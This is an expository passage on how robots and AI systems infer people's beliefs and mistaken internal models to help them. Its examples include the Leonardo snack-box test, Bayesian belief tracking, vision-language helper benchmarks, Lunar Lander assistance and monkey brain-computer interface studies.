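Leonardo stores each action it can perform as a *schema*, which links the action to the conditions it requires and the result it should produce. For example, getting cookies out of a box requires the box to be open, and opening the box requires the lock to be undone. When Leonardo has a goal of its own, it works backward from that goal to an action it can perform now.

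To interpret someone else's actions, Leonardo works backwards from movement to goal. It maps the person's arm movements onto its own body and looks for the closest match among its own movements. Suppose the match is a reach, and the person's hand is near the lock on box A. Undoing the lock is a step towards opening the box, which is a step towards getting what is inside. Leonardo's own record has chips in box A, but the person's record has cookies there, so Leonardo infers that the person wants cookies.

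Leonardo then switches to its own record, where the cookies are in box B, and looks for actions that would achieve the goal. It can unlock box B or release a matching packet of cookies from a dispenser. Breazeal and colleagues suggest choosing whichever takes less effort.

Like the Bayesian calculation earlier, this method reverses planning, but it uses rules instead of probabilities. Leonardo moves up from one schema to the next and stops when more than one continuation is possible. It also keeps only one explanation of what the person is doing, so it cannot treat a false belief as likely and an unusual goal as less likely but possible. The researchers acknowledged that more complex settings would require assigning probabilities to several hypotheses.

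### Cookies and chips

In the basic version of the test, a helper and an actor both watch an experimenter put cookies in box A and chips in box B, then lock the boxes. The actor leaves, and the experimenter swaps the contents. The actor returns, reads on a card which snack to fetch, and starts trying to open box A. The helper, who has not seen the card, has a spare packet of each snack. The helper should offer the cookies, even though box A now contains chips.

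In one respect, this tests belief reasoning better than the caterpillar experiment. In that experiment, a child could expect the man to want his toy without considering what he believed, as the teleological account proposes. Here, the actor has shown no earlier interest in either snack, so the helper can identify the goal only by considering what the actor thinks is in box A. A helper who went by the true contents would offer the chips.

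Twenty people aged 18 to 65 from the MIT community acted as helpers in this task and several variants. They could not talk, and they could use only one packet per task. The actor tried the lock's combinations in order, which gave the helpers 30 to 45 seconds to act. In one variant, the actor went for a third box containing the key to the box they thought held the chips. In another, one actor missed the swap but a second saw it, and each later tried to open box A.

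| Situation | Right snack | Wrong snack | Gesture only | Something else or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | 16 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Actor missed the swap | 14 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Actor missed the swap and went for the key | 13 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Two actors: the one who missed the swap | 14 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Two actors: the one who saw the swap | 13 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Most of the gestures pointed the actor to the right box or key, and a few showed that the contents had been swapped. One participant prised the locked box open. Breazeal and colleagues were surprised by how many mistakes people made. Several participants said they had trouble remembering where the snacks were and who had seen what. People also made mistakes when the actor had no false belief. Two offered the wrong snack when nobody had moved anything, and four offered the wrong one to the actor who knew about the swap.

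Leonardo isn't dexterous enough to hand over a packet, so the researchers gave it a control panel that opened either of two small boxes near the actor, one with cookies and one with chips. Leonardo opened the correct box in every task. When the researchers took the panel away, Leonardo pointed to the right box or key if the actor was mistaken, and did nothing if the actor was already doing the right thing.

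The two set-ups make a clearer distinction than the infant experiments do between helping someone who keeps a false belief and correcting that belief. With the panel, the actor gets a matching packet from another box and can go on believing that the original is in box A. Without the panel, Leonardo can help only by giving the actor information. Leonardo used the panel whenever it had one, rather than weighing the two kinds of help against each other as planners that choose when to speak do.

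The tests show that keeping a separate record for each person is enough to choose the right help when the robot can perceive nearly everything. They don't show that Leonardo outperformed people. Ten motion-capture cameras tracked reflective markers on the snacks, boxes and locks, and on the actors' headbands and gloves, so the robot could locate everything to within millimetres. It also had nothing to forget and only a handful of possible goals to consider. The paper describes what the robot did in each task but doesn't give a success rate over many trials.

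The same records helped a simulated Leonardo learn from a teacher with an incomplete view. The teacher put pegs into all the blocks she could see, but a barrier hid a blue block from her, so its hole stayed empty. Leonardo learned the rule "fill all but blue" when it ignored her perspective, but preferred "fill all" when it took her perspective into account. Human learners showed a similar difference. When a teacher gave the demonstration in person, six of 20 learners chose to fill every hole and one chose a rule that left out the hidden block. Of the 21 who saw only pictures of the result, one chose to fill every hole and 12 chose a rule that left out the hidden block. The remaining learners chose other rules. The teacher was ignorant of the block rather than mistaken about it, but overlooking ignorance can lead an observer to infer the wrong goal, just as overlooking a false belief can.

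### Adding probabilities

Hellou, Vinanzi and Cangelosi (2023), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind for False Belief Understanding in Human-Robot Interaction*, rebuilt the caterpillar experiment for a Pepper robot, using the model that Baker and colleagues had tested on the student looking for lunch. A red ball replaces the caterpillar. The robot gives each possible location of the ball a probability in the searcher's mind and updates it at every step:

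b_t(y_t) ∝ P(o_t | x_t, y_t) × P(x_t, y_t | x_{t−1}, y_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) × b_{t−1}(y_{t−1})

Here b_t(y_t) is how strongly the searcher believes at time t that the ball is at y_t. The first term is the chance that the searcher would see what they saw, o_t, if the ball were at y_t. The middle term describes how the searcher's position x and the ball's location y change after the searcher's action a. The last term is how strongly the searcher believed in the previous location. A searcher who is out of the room doesn't see the switch, so they still believe the ball is in the old box. The robot infers the searcher's belief and their interest in the ball together, from where the searcher goes.

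Hellou and colleagues ran 500 simulated sequences, each with eight visits to the boxes. The share of cases in which the model inferred a false belief closely followed the true share, though matching the overall share is weaker evidence than getting each case right. Interest in the ball was harder to infer, since a person in the middle of the room gives little sign of what they want. When the searcher wanted the ball half the time, the model inferred interest less than 40% of the time, counting every moment and not just those beside a box.

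In a demonstration with real people, Pepper pointed to the box containing the ball when the searcher had not seen it moved. When the searcher had seen the move but still went to the empty box, Pepper said that they weren't interested in the ball. Most of the 18-month-olds in the original experiment were more helpful and opened the empty box. Pepper's model did not include this option because it represented only whether the searcher wanted the ball, not what else they might want. The researchers had not yet compared Pepper's inferences with those of human observers.

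Leonardo and Pepper both used markers to help them recognise things. *Joint Inference of States, Robot Knowledge, and Human (False-)Beliefs* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2020) instead used ordinary video, in which a program can easily confuse two red cups or lose one behind somebody's arm. The system combines up to four camera views and looks for the most probable account of where every person and object is. It then assumes that each person believes an area is still as it was when a camera last saw that person there.

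The system correctly answered 81% of 200 questions about where a person thought a particular cup was, compared with 39% for choosing at random among similar-looking cups. On 100 questions about single-camera videos, including some that required deciding how to help, it scored 94%, compared with 46% for guessing.

In one of the helping scenes, somebody empties one of two milk cartons, and another person later reaches for the empty one. If that person didn't see it being emptied, the helper should hand them the full carton. If they did, they presumably want to throw the empty one away, so the helper should hand them that. The system gets both cases right with a fixed rule, which gives people the object they are reaching for if their belief about it is true and the nearest suitable alternative if it is false. The rule would fail if someone wrongly believed the carton was full but wanted it for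 another reason, such as to move it and wipe up a spill underneath.

### Vision-language models as helpers

Vision-language models, which take in images or video as well as text, don't need a hand-written list of snacks and locks. In principle they could recognise almost any household activity. In *MindPower*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested whether these models could also act on what people believe. Their benchmark contains 590 scenes from two home simulators. In 390 scenes a person has a false belief, usually about where something is. In the other 200 the person has an unstated goal, such as getting past an obstacle in a wheelchair.

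In a typical scene, Alice puts an apple on the kitchen table and leaves. David moves it to the refrigerator, and Alice comes back and walks around. The model watches the whole video and writes out six layers of reasoning, starting with what happened and ending with a list of actions for the robot. In the layer on beliefs, a good answer includes both Alice's belief that the apple is on the table and its actual location in the refrigerator. The reference actions are to walk to the refrigerator, open it, pick up the apple and walk to Alice.

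GPT-4o produced 2.91% of the reference actions and Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.54%. The researchers' model, trained on four fifths of the scenes, produced 15.40% on the rest. Human participants produced only 26.26%, so matching one particular list of steps must account for much of the difficulty. A person who told Alice to look in the refrigerator would have helped her but matched none of the four actions. The trained model also had a chance to learn how the annotators wrote their lists, so its lead over GPT-4o overstates how much better it understands people.

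The models often guessed a person's goal from the room instead of the person's behaviour. For example, they predicted that someone in a kitchen wanted to clean when that person was looking for something another person had taken. GPT-4o scored 2.91% when it wrote out the six layers and 0.82% when it skipped straight to the decision and the actions. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning raised the lower score only to 0.90%. Some models, such as small open-source ones, did much better when the people in the scene talked, which suggests that they could use beliefs expressed in words more easily than beliefs they had to infer from movement.

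The benchmark labels the false-belief scenes "False-Belief Correction", but the robot often does more than correct the belief. In Alice's scene, the reference decision is to correct her belief by opening the refrigerator and giving her the apple. This gets her the apple without first changing her belief, but it also shows her that the apple isn't on the table, and if she watches the robot fetch it, she learns where it was. A high score therefore doesn't show whether a model can inform someone or only bring them things. In some scenes, the camera cannot see where the object went, and the robot is supposed to remind the person that it has moved. This corrects the belief, but the person still has to search.

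### Knowing when to step in

In *MindPower*, the model sees the whole video before it answers, and its answer doesn't affect the scene. Zhang and colleagues turned these scenes into a live test, MindHelper, in which the robot sees events as they happen and its actions change what happens next. As in the earlier example of David's apple, the robot should step in only when someone is stuck.

The MindClaw system keeps two tables. The first lists where each object is, as far as the robot can tell, and the second lists where each person thinks it is. For example, the first can list an apple as in the refrigerator while the second records that David thinks it is on the table. After each new observation, a component called the Trigger chooses whether to update either table, start reasoning about a person's mental state, generate an action, or do nothing. The robot acts on a mismatch between the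 tables only if the reasoning step finds that the mismatch is hindering the person.

The researchers measured how often the robot stepped in at the right time when someone needed help, how often it stayed out of the way when nobody did, and how often it completed the task.

| System | Stepped in on time when needed | Stayed silent when not needed | Average of the two | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
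| GPT-5.4 | 10.59% | 99.51% | 55.05% | 3.80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.00% | 86.61% | 43.31% | 2.25% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 12.05% | 94.27% | 53.16% | 0.00% |
| OneThinker | 0.00% | 100.00% | 50.00% | 0.00% |
| MindClaw | 35.71% | 99.90% | 67.81% | 14.36% |

The paper's abstract gives MindClaw's first figure as 36.63%, but 35.71% is the one that fits the average in the results table.

A switched-off robot would score 100% on silence, so the models' high silence scores are weak evidence of helping at the right times. OneThinker, a model built for reasoning about video, stayed silent in every episode, including those in which someone needed help. A small version of Qwen3-VL was silent in 98.86% of episodes. Averaging the silence score with the rate of helping when needed doesn't solve the problem, because a switched-off robot would still score 50%. GPT-5.4 is only about five points above that, and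 Gemini 3.1 Pro is below it. MindClaw did better than the other models, but it still missed almost two thirds of the episodes in which someone needed help.

Removing MindClaw's belief table reduced its task completion from 14.36% to zero, but the average of its two timing scores fell only to 61.39%. Since the silence score cannot exceed 100%, the robot must still have stepped in on time in at least 22.78% of the episodes that called for it, more than twice GPT-5.4's rate. The robot could apparently often tell that something was wrong without working out what to do about it.

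This is good evidence that MindClaw depends on its belief table, but not that every helper needs one. The researchers designed the Trigger to work with the table, so removing the table may have disrupted other parts of the system. Removing the learned rules that guide the Trigger reduced task completion nearly as much, to 3.06%. Without those rules, the Trigger often did nothing when it should have recorded a person's belief, so there was no mismatch to notice later.

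### Results for newer models

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released stronger models since the MindHelper tests. The researchers tested GPT-5.5 only as the Trigger inside MindClaw, where it chose the right step 89.71% of the time, compared with 88.76% for Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model. Cases in which the model chose to do nothing inflate these scores too. Without those cases, GPT-5.5 scored 64.14% and Qwen3-4B scored 60.54%.

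*SpatialToM* (Yin, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest models discussed here, Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 1,172 questions about simulated homes. The questions are about what another agent can see, what it has seen before and what it therefore believes. In one example, the observer has seen four books but its partner has seen only two. When the partner asks for "the book on the table", the observer has to remember what the partner has seen to work out which book it means.

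Accuracy rose from 61.1% to 87.1% when the researchers gave the models a perfect record of the physical events, so that they no longer had to work out from images what had happened. This removed about two thirds of the errors. Leonardo had much the same advantage from its motion-capture cameras. The models still struggled with uncertain beliefs and with choosing actions that fitted a partner's. Yin and colleagues also found that models that could answer questions about what a partner knew did not reliably use that information when planning.

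Answering questions about beliefs is easier than helping, so these results don't show how the newest models would do on MindHelper. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two abilities directly, using slightly older models. Teams of AI agents had to complete household tasks in which each agent knew different things, could enter only certain rooms and could send few messages. At the end, the researchers asked each agent what the others knew.

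On the harder half of the tasks, none of the seven models completed any task in all three attempts, although they answered 45.0% of the belief questions correctly on average. Requiring three successes exaggerates the gap, but it is still large when attempts are counted singly. Gemini-Pro succeeded in 6.7% of its attempts at the hard tasks and answered 63.3% of the belief questions correctly, while GPT-5.4 managed 3.3% and 44.2%. However, the researchers had generated these tasks largely from examples that current models had failed, and on the standard tasks the pattern sometimes reversed. There, Gemini-Pro completed 39.2% of its attempts but answered only 27.5% of the belief questions correctly. So a model can fail to act on beliefs it can report, and it can also complete a task without being able to report the beliefs involved.

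### Whether a robot needs to model beliefs at all

That second possibility fits Jung's (2026) objection to the whole approach. *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* argues that robotics relies too heavily on inferring hidden mental states. On the usual account, when someone waves at you in a hallway, you infer that they intend to greet you and then choose to wave back. Jung thinks the two of you settle what the wave means by how you respond to each other. He sees the classic false-belief test as a misleading model for social life because the child only watches. He also points out that large language models give sensible replies by predicting a plausible next step, without a separate stage for inferring mental states.

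Jung thinks theory of mind has a place but covers only some situations, and that robots built on it will eventually stop improving. He prefers robots that keep an interaction going, repair it when it goes wrong, and treat each action partly as a test of what the other person wants.

A household robot could sometimes ask what a person wants instead of inferring it from her actions and beliefs. If Alice is wandering around the kitchen, the robot could ask what she is looking for. Once she says "the apple", it needs to know only where the apple is, not what she believes about the table.

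But the snack test shows the limits of this. Two people reach for the same box in the same way, but one wants chips and the other wants cookies. They differ in whether they saw an earlier event, so a robot that helps without asking has to keep some record of who saw it. Even a spoken request, such as one for "the book on the table", may depend on such a record. A model trained to predict the next helpful action would also need this information, whether or not its designers called it a belief. The record can be simple, though. Leonardo's is a filtered copy of its own observations, which is closer to the idea that infants "register" what others have encountered than to a full theory of other minds.

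Belief inference also works well when the helper treats its own actions as tests of its guess. In the earlier two-box example, the helper ended up 79% sure that the person wanted the object. Suppose it opens box B and the person ignores what is inside. If someone who wants the object would ignore it 5% of the time, and someone who just wants a box open would do so 80% of the time, the probability that the person wants the object falls to about 19%. The helper can then open box A. A mistaken guess does little harm here, because the helper can correct it from the person's reaction. It would do far more harm in a case Hellou and colleagues mention, where a robot keeps track of a patient's medication and has to stop them from taking the wrong one.

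All these records are also limited to where things are and what state they are in. Bill can see his thermostat, and no event he missed would explain why he turns it up too far. A robot that compared its table of facts with its table of Bill's beliefs would find no mismatch. To help him, it would have to infer what he thinks the dial does.

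## Lunar Lander: helping a player who misjudges the physics

Reddy and colleagues developed a way to infer mistakes like Bill's from a person's actions. They tested it on Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player uses a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Beginners crash a lot, and they seemed to the researchers to play as though gravity were weaker than it is.

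A player who underestimates gravity will fire the engine too late for the real game, but at about the right time for a game with weaker gravity. If the helper can work out which physics the player has in mind, it can work out what each key press was meant to achieve and use a different command to achieve it.

### Finding the physics the player believes in

A state, s, describes the lander's position, speed and tilt, and where the flags are. An action, a, is one of six commands: left thruster, right thruster or neither, each with the main engine on or off. The physics is a function T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to the next state s′. The real game's function is T_real, and the player's internal model is T_φ, where φ is the set of numbers that the program has to estimate.

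The method assumes that the player chooses actions by the softmax rule introduced earlier:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(Q(s, a′))

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s. There is no separate β here, because making all the rewards larger has the same effect as raising β. The values have to satisfy the soft Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ], where s′ follows T(· | s, a)

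V(s) = log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a))

The value of an action is its immediate reward, R, plus the average value of the states it might lead to, with the discount factor γ determining how much later rewards count. The value of a state, V, is a softened maximum of the values of the actions available there. V is close to the best action's value when that action is much better than the others, and a little higher when several are nearly as good.

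The T in this equation is the physics the player believes in. If the player thinks the lander falls slowly, they expect leaving the engine off near the ground to lead to good states. That action therefore has a high value under T, and they will probably take it, even though it has a low value under the real physics.

A program usually learns physics from records of a state, an action and what happened next. That doesn't work here, because the program needs to know what the player *expected* to happen next, and no record contains that. So Reddy and colleagues use tasks whose goals they already know. They know where the flags are in each practice game, so they can write down the reward function. Only the believed physics is then missing, and the program looks for the version that makes the player's recorded actions most probable. It does this by minimising

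−Σ_i Σ_(s,a) log π_i(a | s) + (ρ/2) Σ_i Σ_(s,a) δ_i(s, a)²

The first part covers the actions the player took in each task i and is small when the softmax rule gives those actions high probability. In the second part, δ is the Bellman error, the difference between the two sides of the soft Bellman equation. This part penalises values that don't follow from the believed physics, and the constant ρ sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, the program could choose whatever values best fitted the key presses, and it couldn't infer the believed physics from them.

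Each task has its own values, because the flags are in a different place in each, but all the tasks share one internal model, T_φ. The method needs several tasks with known goals, because a single task is compatible with too many internal models. It also requires knowledge of the real physics.

### Doing what the player expected

Once the program has an internal model, it can help with tasks whose goals it doesn't know. When the player presses a key, a_h, the helper predicts the next state the player expects. It then executes the action whose real result is closest to that:

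a = argmin_a D_KL( T_φ(s′ | s, a_h) ‖ T_real(s′ | s, a) )

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D_KL(P ‖ W) = Σ_x P(x) log( P(x) / W(x) )

Here P is the probability distribution over outcomes that the player expects, and W is the distribution that an action would really produce. The divergence is the average of log(P/W) over the outcomes the player expects. It is zero if the action does exactly what the player expects and large if the action seldom does.

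For example, in one of the researchers' simulated tasks, a user moves around a grid of 49 squares with four keys, but the keys are scrambled. Suppose "left" moves the user down and "up" moves them left, but the user doesn't know this.

The helper first has to discover the false belief. Suppose the target in a practice task is in the user's row, further to the left, and, to use invented numbers, a step towards it has a value of 2 and any other step a value of 0. Someone who thinks "left" moves them left will press it with probability e² / (e² + 3), or about 0.71. Someone who knows it moves them down will press it with probability 1 / (e² + 3), or about 0.10. A single press therefore favours the false belief by about 7 to 1, and three such presses, each from a square in the target's row, favour it by about 400 to 1.

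Now the user has a new target, which the helper doesn't know, and presses "left". The user expects to arrive one square to the left, so the helper compares that with what each key really does:

| Key the helper could execute | Where it really moves the user | Divergence from what the user expects |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Left | 0 |
| Left | Down | Infinite |
| Right | Up | Infinite |
| Down | Right | Infinite |

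The helper executes "up" and the user moves left. If the grid were slippery and "up" moved the user left only 90% of the time, the divergence would be log(1/0.9), or about 0.1. A key that moved the user left 5% of the time would have a divergence of about 3, so the helper would still choose "up".

In a game with continuous positions, an action will rarely produce exactly the state the player expects. But if the expected state and the real one are both modeled as bell curves with the same small spread, the divergence between them is proportional to the squared distance between their centers. The assistant then chooses the action that brings the game closest to the state the player expected.

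This is acting around the belief, since the user reaches the target and can go on thinking that the "left" key moves them left. It resembles literal help in that the helper serves each step the person is trying to take and never has to identify the final goal. That is useful when the goal is hard to describe, but it means the helper follows the person's plan. If the player has planned a descent that works only in the imagined physics, the helper can reproduce it only as far as the real engines allow. Likewise, no command will make Bill's furnace heat the house as fast as he expects.

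### Simulated users with known mistakes

Reddy and colleagues began with simulated users because they could choose the false belief and check whether the program recovered it. On the grid, one user's keys had the same scrambled effects everywhere, while the effects of another user's keys depended on the square. The program had 1,000 demonstrations for each training task. It learned both internal models, more accurately when the scrambling was the same throughout the grid, and helped the users reach their targets.

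The researchers also tried limiting the search to internal models in which the user mistakes one real action for another. This ruled out beliefs such as expecting pressing a key to cause a jump across the grid. The restriction improved accuracy when the scrambling was uniform but had mixed effects when it varied from square to square.

In another simulation, a user had to move a point to a target in a square one unit wide. The arrow keys changed the point's velocity, so it kept moving after the user let go. The user believed there was no inertia and that the keys moved the point directly. The simulation took this false belief from a classic finding that people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia when they judge how objects will move.

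This user expects each press to move the point 0.01 units, but a press actually changes its velocity by 0.01 units per step. Starting from rest, the user expects ten presses to the right to move the point 0.10 units and leave it there. Under the real physics, the point has moved 0.45 units by then and is still travelling at 0.10 units per step. Without help, the user swung back and forth around the target or flew out of bounds.

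The program described the user's internal model with eight numbers. Two of them set how much of the current velocity carries over to the next step, and their real value is 1. The program estimated both at 0, which amounts to believing there is no inertia. It also correctly found that the user thought the keys changed position instead of velocity. With the helper, the user tended to go straight to the target.

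Reddy and colleagues also used their simulated grid users to show that a recovered internal model helps a program infer rewards. All these simulations show that the algorithm finds a false belief when its assumptions hold. The users were programmed to follow the softmax rule and never learn from their mistakes, so the results can't show whether people behave that way.

### Twelve players

The researchers then recruited nine men and three women, with an average age of 24. After 9 to 18 practice games, each person played 45 games with the helper and 45 without it. The order varied so that practice would not favour one condition. The flags could be in any of nine places.

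The program considered 100 random settings of the game's seven physical parameters, which included engine power and game speed. Game speed mattered far more than the other six. It sets how much simulated time passes at each step, so a lower speed means smaller forces and slower motion. The players' actions made the most sense in a game that ran more slowly than the real one. The helper therefore predicted what each key press would have done in the slower game and chose the command that would come closest to that effect in the real game.

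With the helper, players succeeded significantly more often (F(1,11) = 109.58) and crashed significantly less often (F(1,11) = 126.33), with p < 0.0001 for both. The F value compares the helper's effect with how much that effect varied between players. When there are two conditions, F is the square of the t statistic, so 109.58 implies that the average rise in success was about three times the standard deviation of the players' individual rises, which is a very consistent benefit. These statistics don't show how often people landed safely, and the paper gives the success and crash rates only in a plot.

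The players' own ratings, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), give a rough measure.

| Statement | Without the helper | With the helper |
|---|---|---|
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |
| I improved over time | 3.08 | 5.83 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
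| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |

All these differences were statistically significant except the one for "My actions were carried out". Even with the helper, the average answer to "I didn't crash" was below the midpoint, so crashes must still have been fairly common.

The last two rows show that, without the helper, players mostly disagreed that the game had carried out their *intended* actions, even though it executed every command exactly as they gave it. With the helper, the game often executed something other than what they had pressed, but they felt that it was doing what they meant. They also felt that they understood the physics better. The physics had not changed, but the lander was behaving more as they expected.

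The lander's average speed fell by 30%, and actions per minute rose from 18 to 84. Reddy and colleagues argue that switching quickly between thrusters helped players keep the lander stable. But it isn't clear whether the 84 actions were the players' own key presses or the commands the game executed after the helper altered them.

Several features of the study make the inferred belief less impressive than the improvement in play. The internal model had seven parameters, but one of them had most of the influence. The program also fitted its model to the unassisted games of all earlier participants, rather than to each player's own, so that some players could start with the helper. Afterwards the researchers fitted a model to each player's own unassisted games and confirmed that it matched the one they had used. The match may mean that beginners share the same misjudgement, or that a model with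 one influential parameter is too coarse to show how they differ.

The study also didn't test a helper that just slowed the lander's responses without inferring anything, which might have done nearly as well. The comparison with unassisted play shows that the assistance worked, but not how much of the benefit came from estimating the player's belief.

### Wrong about the physics, or too slow?

The players may have known how the lander would move but been unable to plan or react in time. Such players would also play badly at full speed and sensibly in a slower game. The program would then infer the same low game speed and attribute it to a false belief.

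An anonymous reviewer for NIPS 2018, which accepted the paper, asked why a user in the grid experiment who had seen the scrambled keys at work would still be wrong about them, and whether the poor choices might come only from having to act in real time. This is easy to answer for the grid, because the users were simulated and the researchers had fixed their beliefs, but harder for people playing Lunar Lander, who watch the lander fall in every game. Reddy and colleagues accept part of the point, noting that people who know the physics perfectly may lack the mental resources to plan with it, and so may plan with a simpler version.

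*Building Assistive Sensorimotor Interfaces through Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, the first author's later thesis (Reddy, 2022), describes simulated pilots that were trained in the real game and so had no false internal model. The best of them landed successfully 72% of the time and crashed 3%. Another, LaggyPilot, was the same kind of pilot, except that at each step it had an 85% chance of having to repeat its previous action. It succeeded 15% of the time and crashed 75%.

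LaggyPilot's handicap is a short delay by human standards. With an 85% chance of repeating, an action lasts 1 / 0.15 steps on average, or about 6.7. The game runs at 50 steps a second, so LaggyPilot had to wait about 0.13 seconds on average before it could change its action. That delay was enough to make an expert pilot perform badly. A third pilot, which occasionally took the wrong action, did about as badly, succeeding 15% of the time and crashing 70% of the time. Frequent crashes are therefore poor evidence that a player is wrong about the physics.

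The players' ratings don't settle the matter either, because people who misjudge gravity and people whose commands always come a moment too late will both feel that the game isn't carrying out their intended actions. Nor does the rise from 18 to 84 actions per minute show that the players had been fast enough all along, since some of those actions may have been the helper's, and a slower lander also gives people more time to press keys.

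A turn-based version of the game could separate the two explanations. Players who are only slow should do well when the game pauses until they move, while players who misjudge gravity should still fire the engine too late. The researchers could also have paused the game and asked people where the lander would be a second later.

In Lunar Lander, the helper makes the lander respond as it would in a slower game, so it does much the same thing whether the player has a false belief about the physics or reacts slowly. The difference matters more for other kinds of help. For example, a lesson on gravity might correct a false belief about it but wouldn't help with slow reactions.

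### A copilot that does not infer beliefs

Reddy's thesis also includes a helper that doesn't infer what the player believes. This "copilot" learns by trial and error how good each action is, given the state of the lander and the key the player is pressing. It isn't given the flags' location, so it has to get that information from the player's key presses. It rules out actions that are much worse than the best one, then chooses the remaining action most like the player's. A setting called pilot tolerance determines how much worse an action must be to be ruled out.

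In simulation, the copilot raised LaggyPilot's success rate from 15% to 28.7% and cut its crash rate from 75% to 18.6%. Twelve people then played 30 games alone and 30 with the copilot. The effects were again large and consistent (F(1,11) = 165.0 for success and 260.0 for crashes). Every player succeeded more often and crashed less often with the copilot. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because this version of the game gave the lander sturdier legs.

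So a helper can be very useful in this game without an explicit model of the player's beliefs. The copilot needs many practice games and a signal for whether each landing succeeded, but it doesn't need to be given the laws of physics. The belief-based helper needs the real physics and some games with known goals, but it can help with a new goal straight away. It also produces an explanation of the player's mistakes that a teacher could use or a researcher could test.

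Reddy presents the copilot as the option for designers who don't know a user's biases or don't want to make assumptions about them. He thinks both methods are most promising for brain–computer interfaces, which let people who have lost the use of their limbs control a device with their brain activity.

### Monkeys steering a cursor

Earlier research on such interfaces provides better evidence that a mistaken internal model can cause errors. In *Learning an Internal Dynamics Model from Control Demonstration* (2013), Golub, Chase and Yu studied a monkey that moved a cursor with its brain activity. They jointly estimated the monkey's internal model, where it thought the cursor was, and how long it took to see the results of its commands. The estimated model differed from the cursor's real behaviour and explained the monkey's brain activity significantly better than the real behaviour did.

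Golub, Yu and Chase (2015), in *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, did a larger study with two rhesus monkeys. The researchers recorded tens of neurons in the primary motor cortex, which helps to control movement. A formula converted this activity into movements of the cursor:

x_t = A x_{t−1} + B u_t + b

Here x_t is the cursor's position and velocity, and u_t is the recorded brain activity. The researchers chose A, B and b, so they knew exactly how every command moved the cursor. They also recorded all the brain activity that controlled it, and both are advantages over Lunar Lander.

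The monkeys hit nearly all their targets, usually in less than a second, but the cursor sometimes took a roundabout path. To find out why, the researchers supposed that each monkey had an internal version of the formula, with its own values for A, B and b. They assumed that the monkey used this version to work out where the cursor must be now, based on what it last saw and the commands it had given since, and then aimed straight at the target. The program looked for the values that best fitted each monkey's behaviour.

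When the researchers interpreted the brain activity using the monkey's internal formula instead of the real one, about 65% of the error in the cursor's direction disappeared (70% for one monkey and 59% for the other). They measured this on trials they had not used to fit the internal formula. Even when the cursor wandered, the monkey's commands would usually have sent it straight to the target if the internal formula had been correct.

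Slow reactions are a less convincing explanation here. Visual information took 100 milliseconds to affect the recorded activity in one monkey and 133 in the other, but the monkeys were compensating for this delay. Their commands pointed most accurately at the target from the cursor's current position. If the monkeys had been reacting late, the commands would have pointed most accurately from where the cursor had been 100 or 133 milliseconds earlier.

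Golub and colleagues tested two other explanations. One was that the monkeys couldn't produce the brain activity needed for some directions, but the gaps between the directions they could produce were typically less than a quarter of a degree. The other was that random variation in the neurons created the appearance of a false internal model. But when the researchers simulated monkeys with a correct internal model and realistic neural noise, the real formula fitted better than the supposed internal one.

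This is good evidence that a mistaken internal model can cause most of the errors in a skilled task, but it doesn't show that the same is true of beginners at Lunar Lander. The monkeys controlled the cursor through an artificial link that they could learn only by using it, whereas people know a lot about falling objects before they start the game.

The study also gives reason to be cautious about inferring internal models from behaviour alone. When the researchers fitted their model to the cursor's movements instead of the neurons, it no longer explained the errors. The useful information was in the detailed pattern of brain activity. The comparison with Lunar Lander isn't exact, because a player's key presses are the full command, but six possible commands carry far less information than tens of neurons. Reddy and colleagues partly compensated by choosing a very simple internal model and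 using games with known goals.

### People who learn as they play

The monkeys' internal models also changed. In one monkey's sessions, the researchers altered the formula partway through so that the cursor's movements seemed to be rotated. Over the following trials, the monkey's internal model moved towards the new formula, then moved back when they restored the old one, though it never fully matched either.

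Reddy and colleagues assume that the player's internal model stays the same. They defend this assumption for people who have had some practice with a machine but still find it hard to control. It is less plausible for a beginner, who may learn something from every crash. If the helper keeps using the beginner's old internal model, it will alter commands that have become correct. In the grid example, a user who discovers that "up" moves them left will start pressing it to go left. The helper still assumes that they expect "up" to move them up, so it will execute "right" and send them the wrong way.

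In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) drop this assumption. They describe the person's internal model by a set of numbers, θ_H, that changes as the person acts and sees what happens. They train a neural network to predict these changes, using recordings of people getting used to a machine. The robot can then predict what a person will learn from each of its movements, and choose movements that teach them something.

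Its reward at each moment is

−‖θ_H − θ*‖² − ‖u − u_H‖²

The first term penalises the difference between the person's internal model and the true one, θ*. The second penalises the difference between the command the robot executes, u, and the one the person gave, u_H. The robot therefore tries to correct the person's belief while changing their commands as little as possible. Reddy's helper also changes the person's commands, but to give them the result they expect, which may leave the false belief in place.

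Tian and colleagues tried this in a simplified Lunar Lander, where a simulated player misjudged how strongly the engines would tilt the craft. The player learned the true effect significantly faster with the teaching robot than when practising alone. The robot then stopped intervening because there was nothing left to correct. In a simulation with a robot arm, the robot had to keep intervening for one kind of learner, which ignored small discrepancies.

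Another simulation showed how a helper can fail if it assumes that people don't learn. A person wanted to put an object in one of three trays but hadn't noticed that only one had enough room. A robot that expected the person to change their mind pushed hard towards the tray with room early on and soon needed to do less. A robot that treated the person's aim as fixed didn't push hard enough to change it. After opposing the person for a while, it switched to literal help, carrying out their commands.

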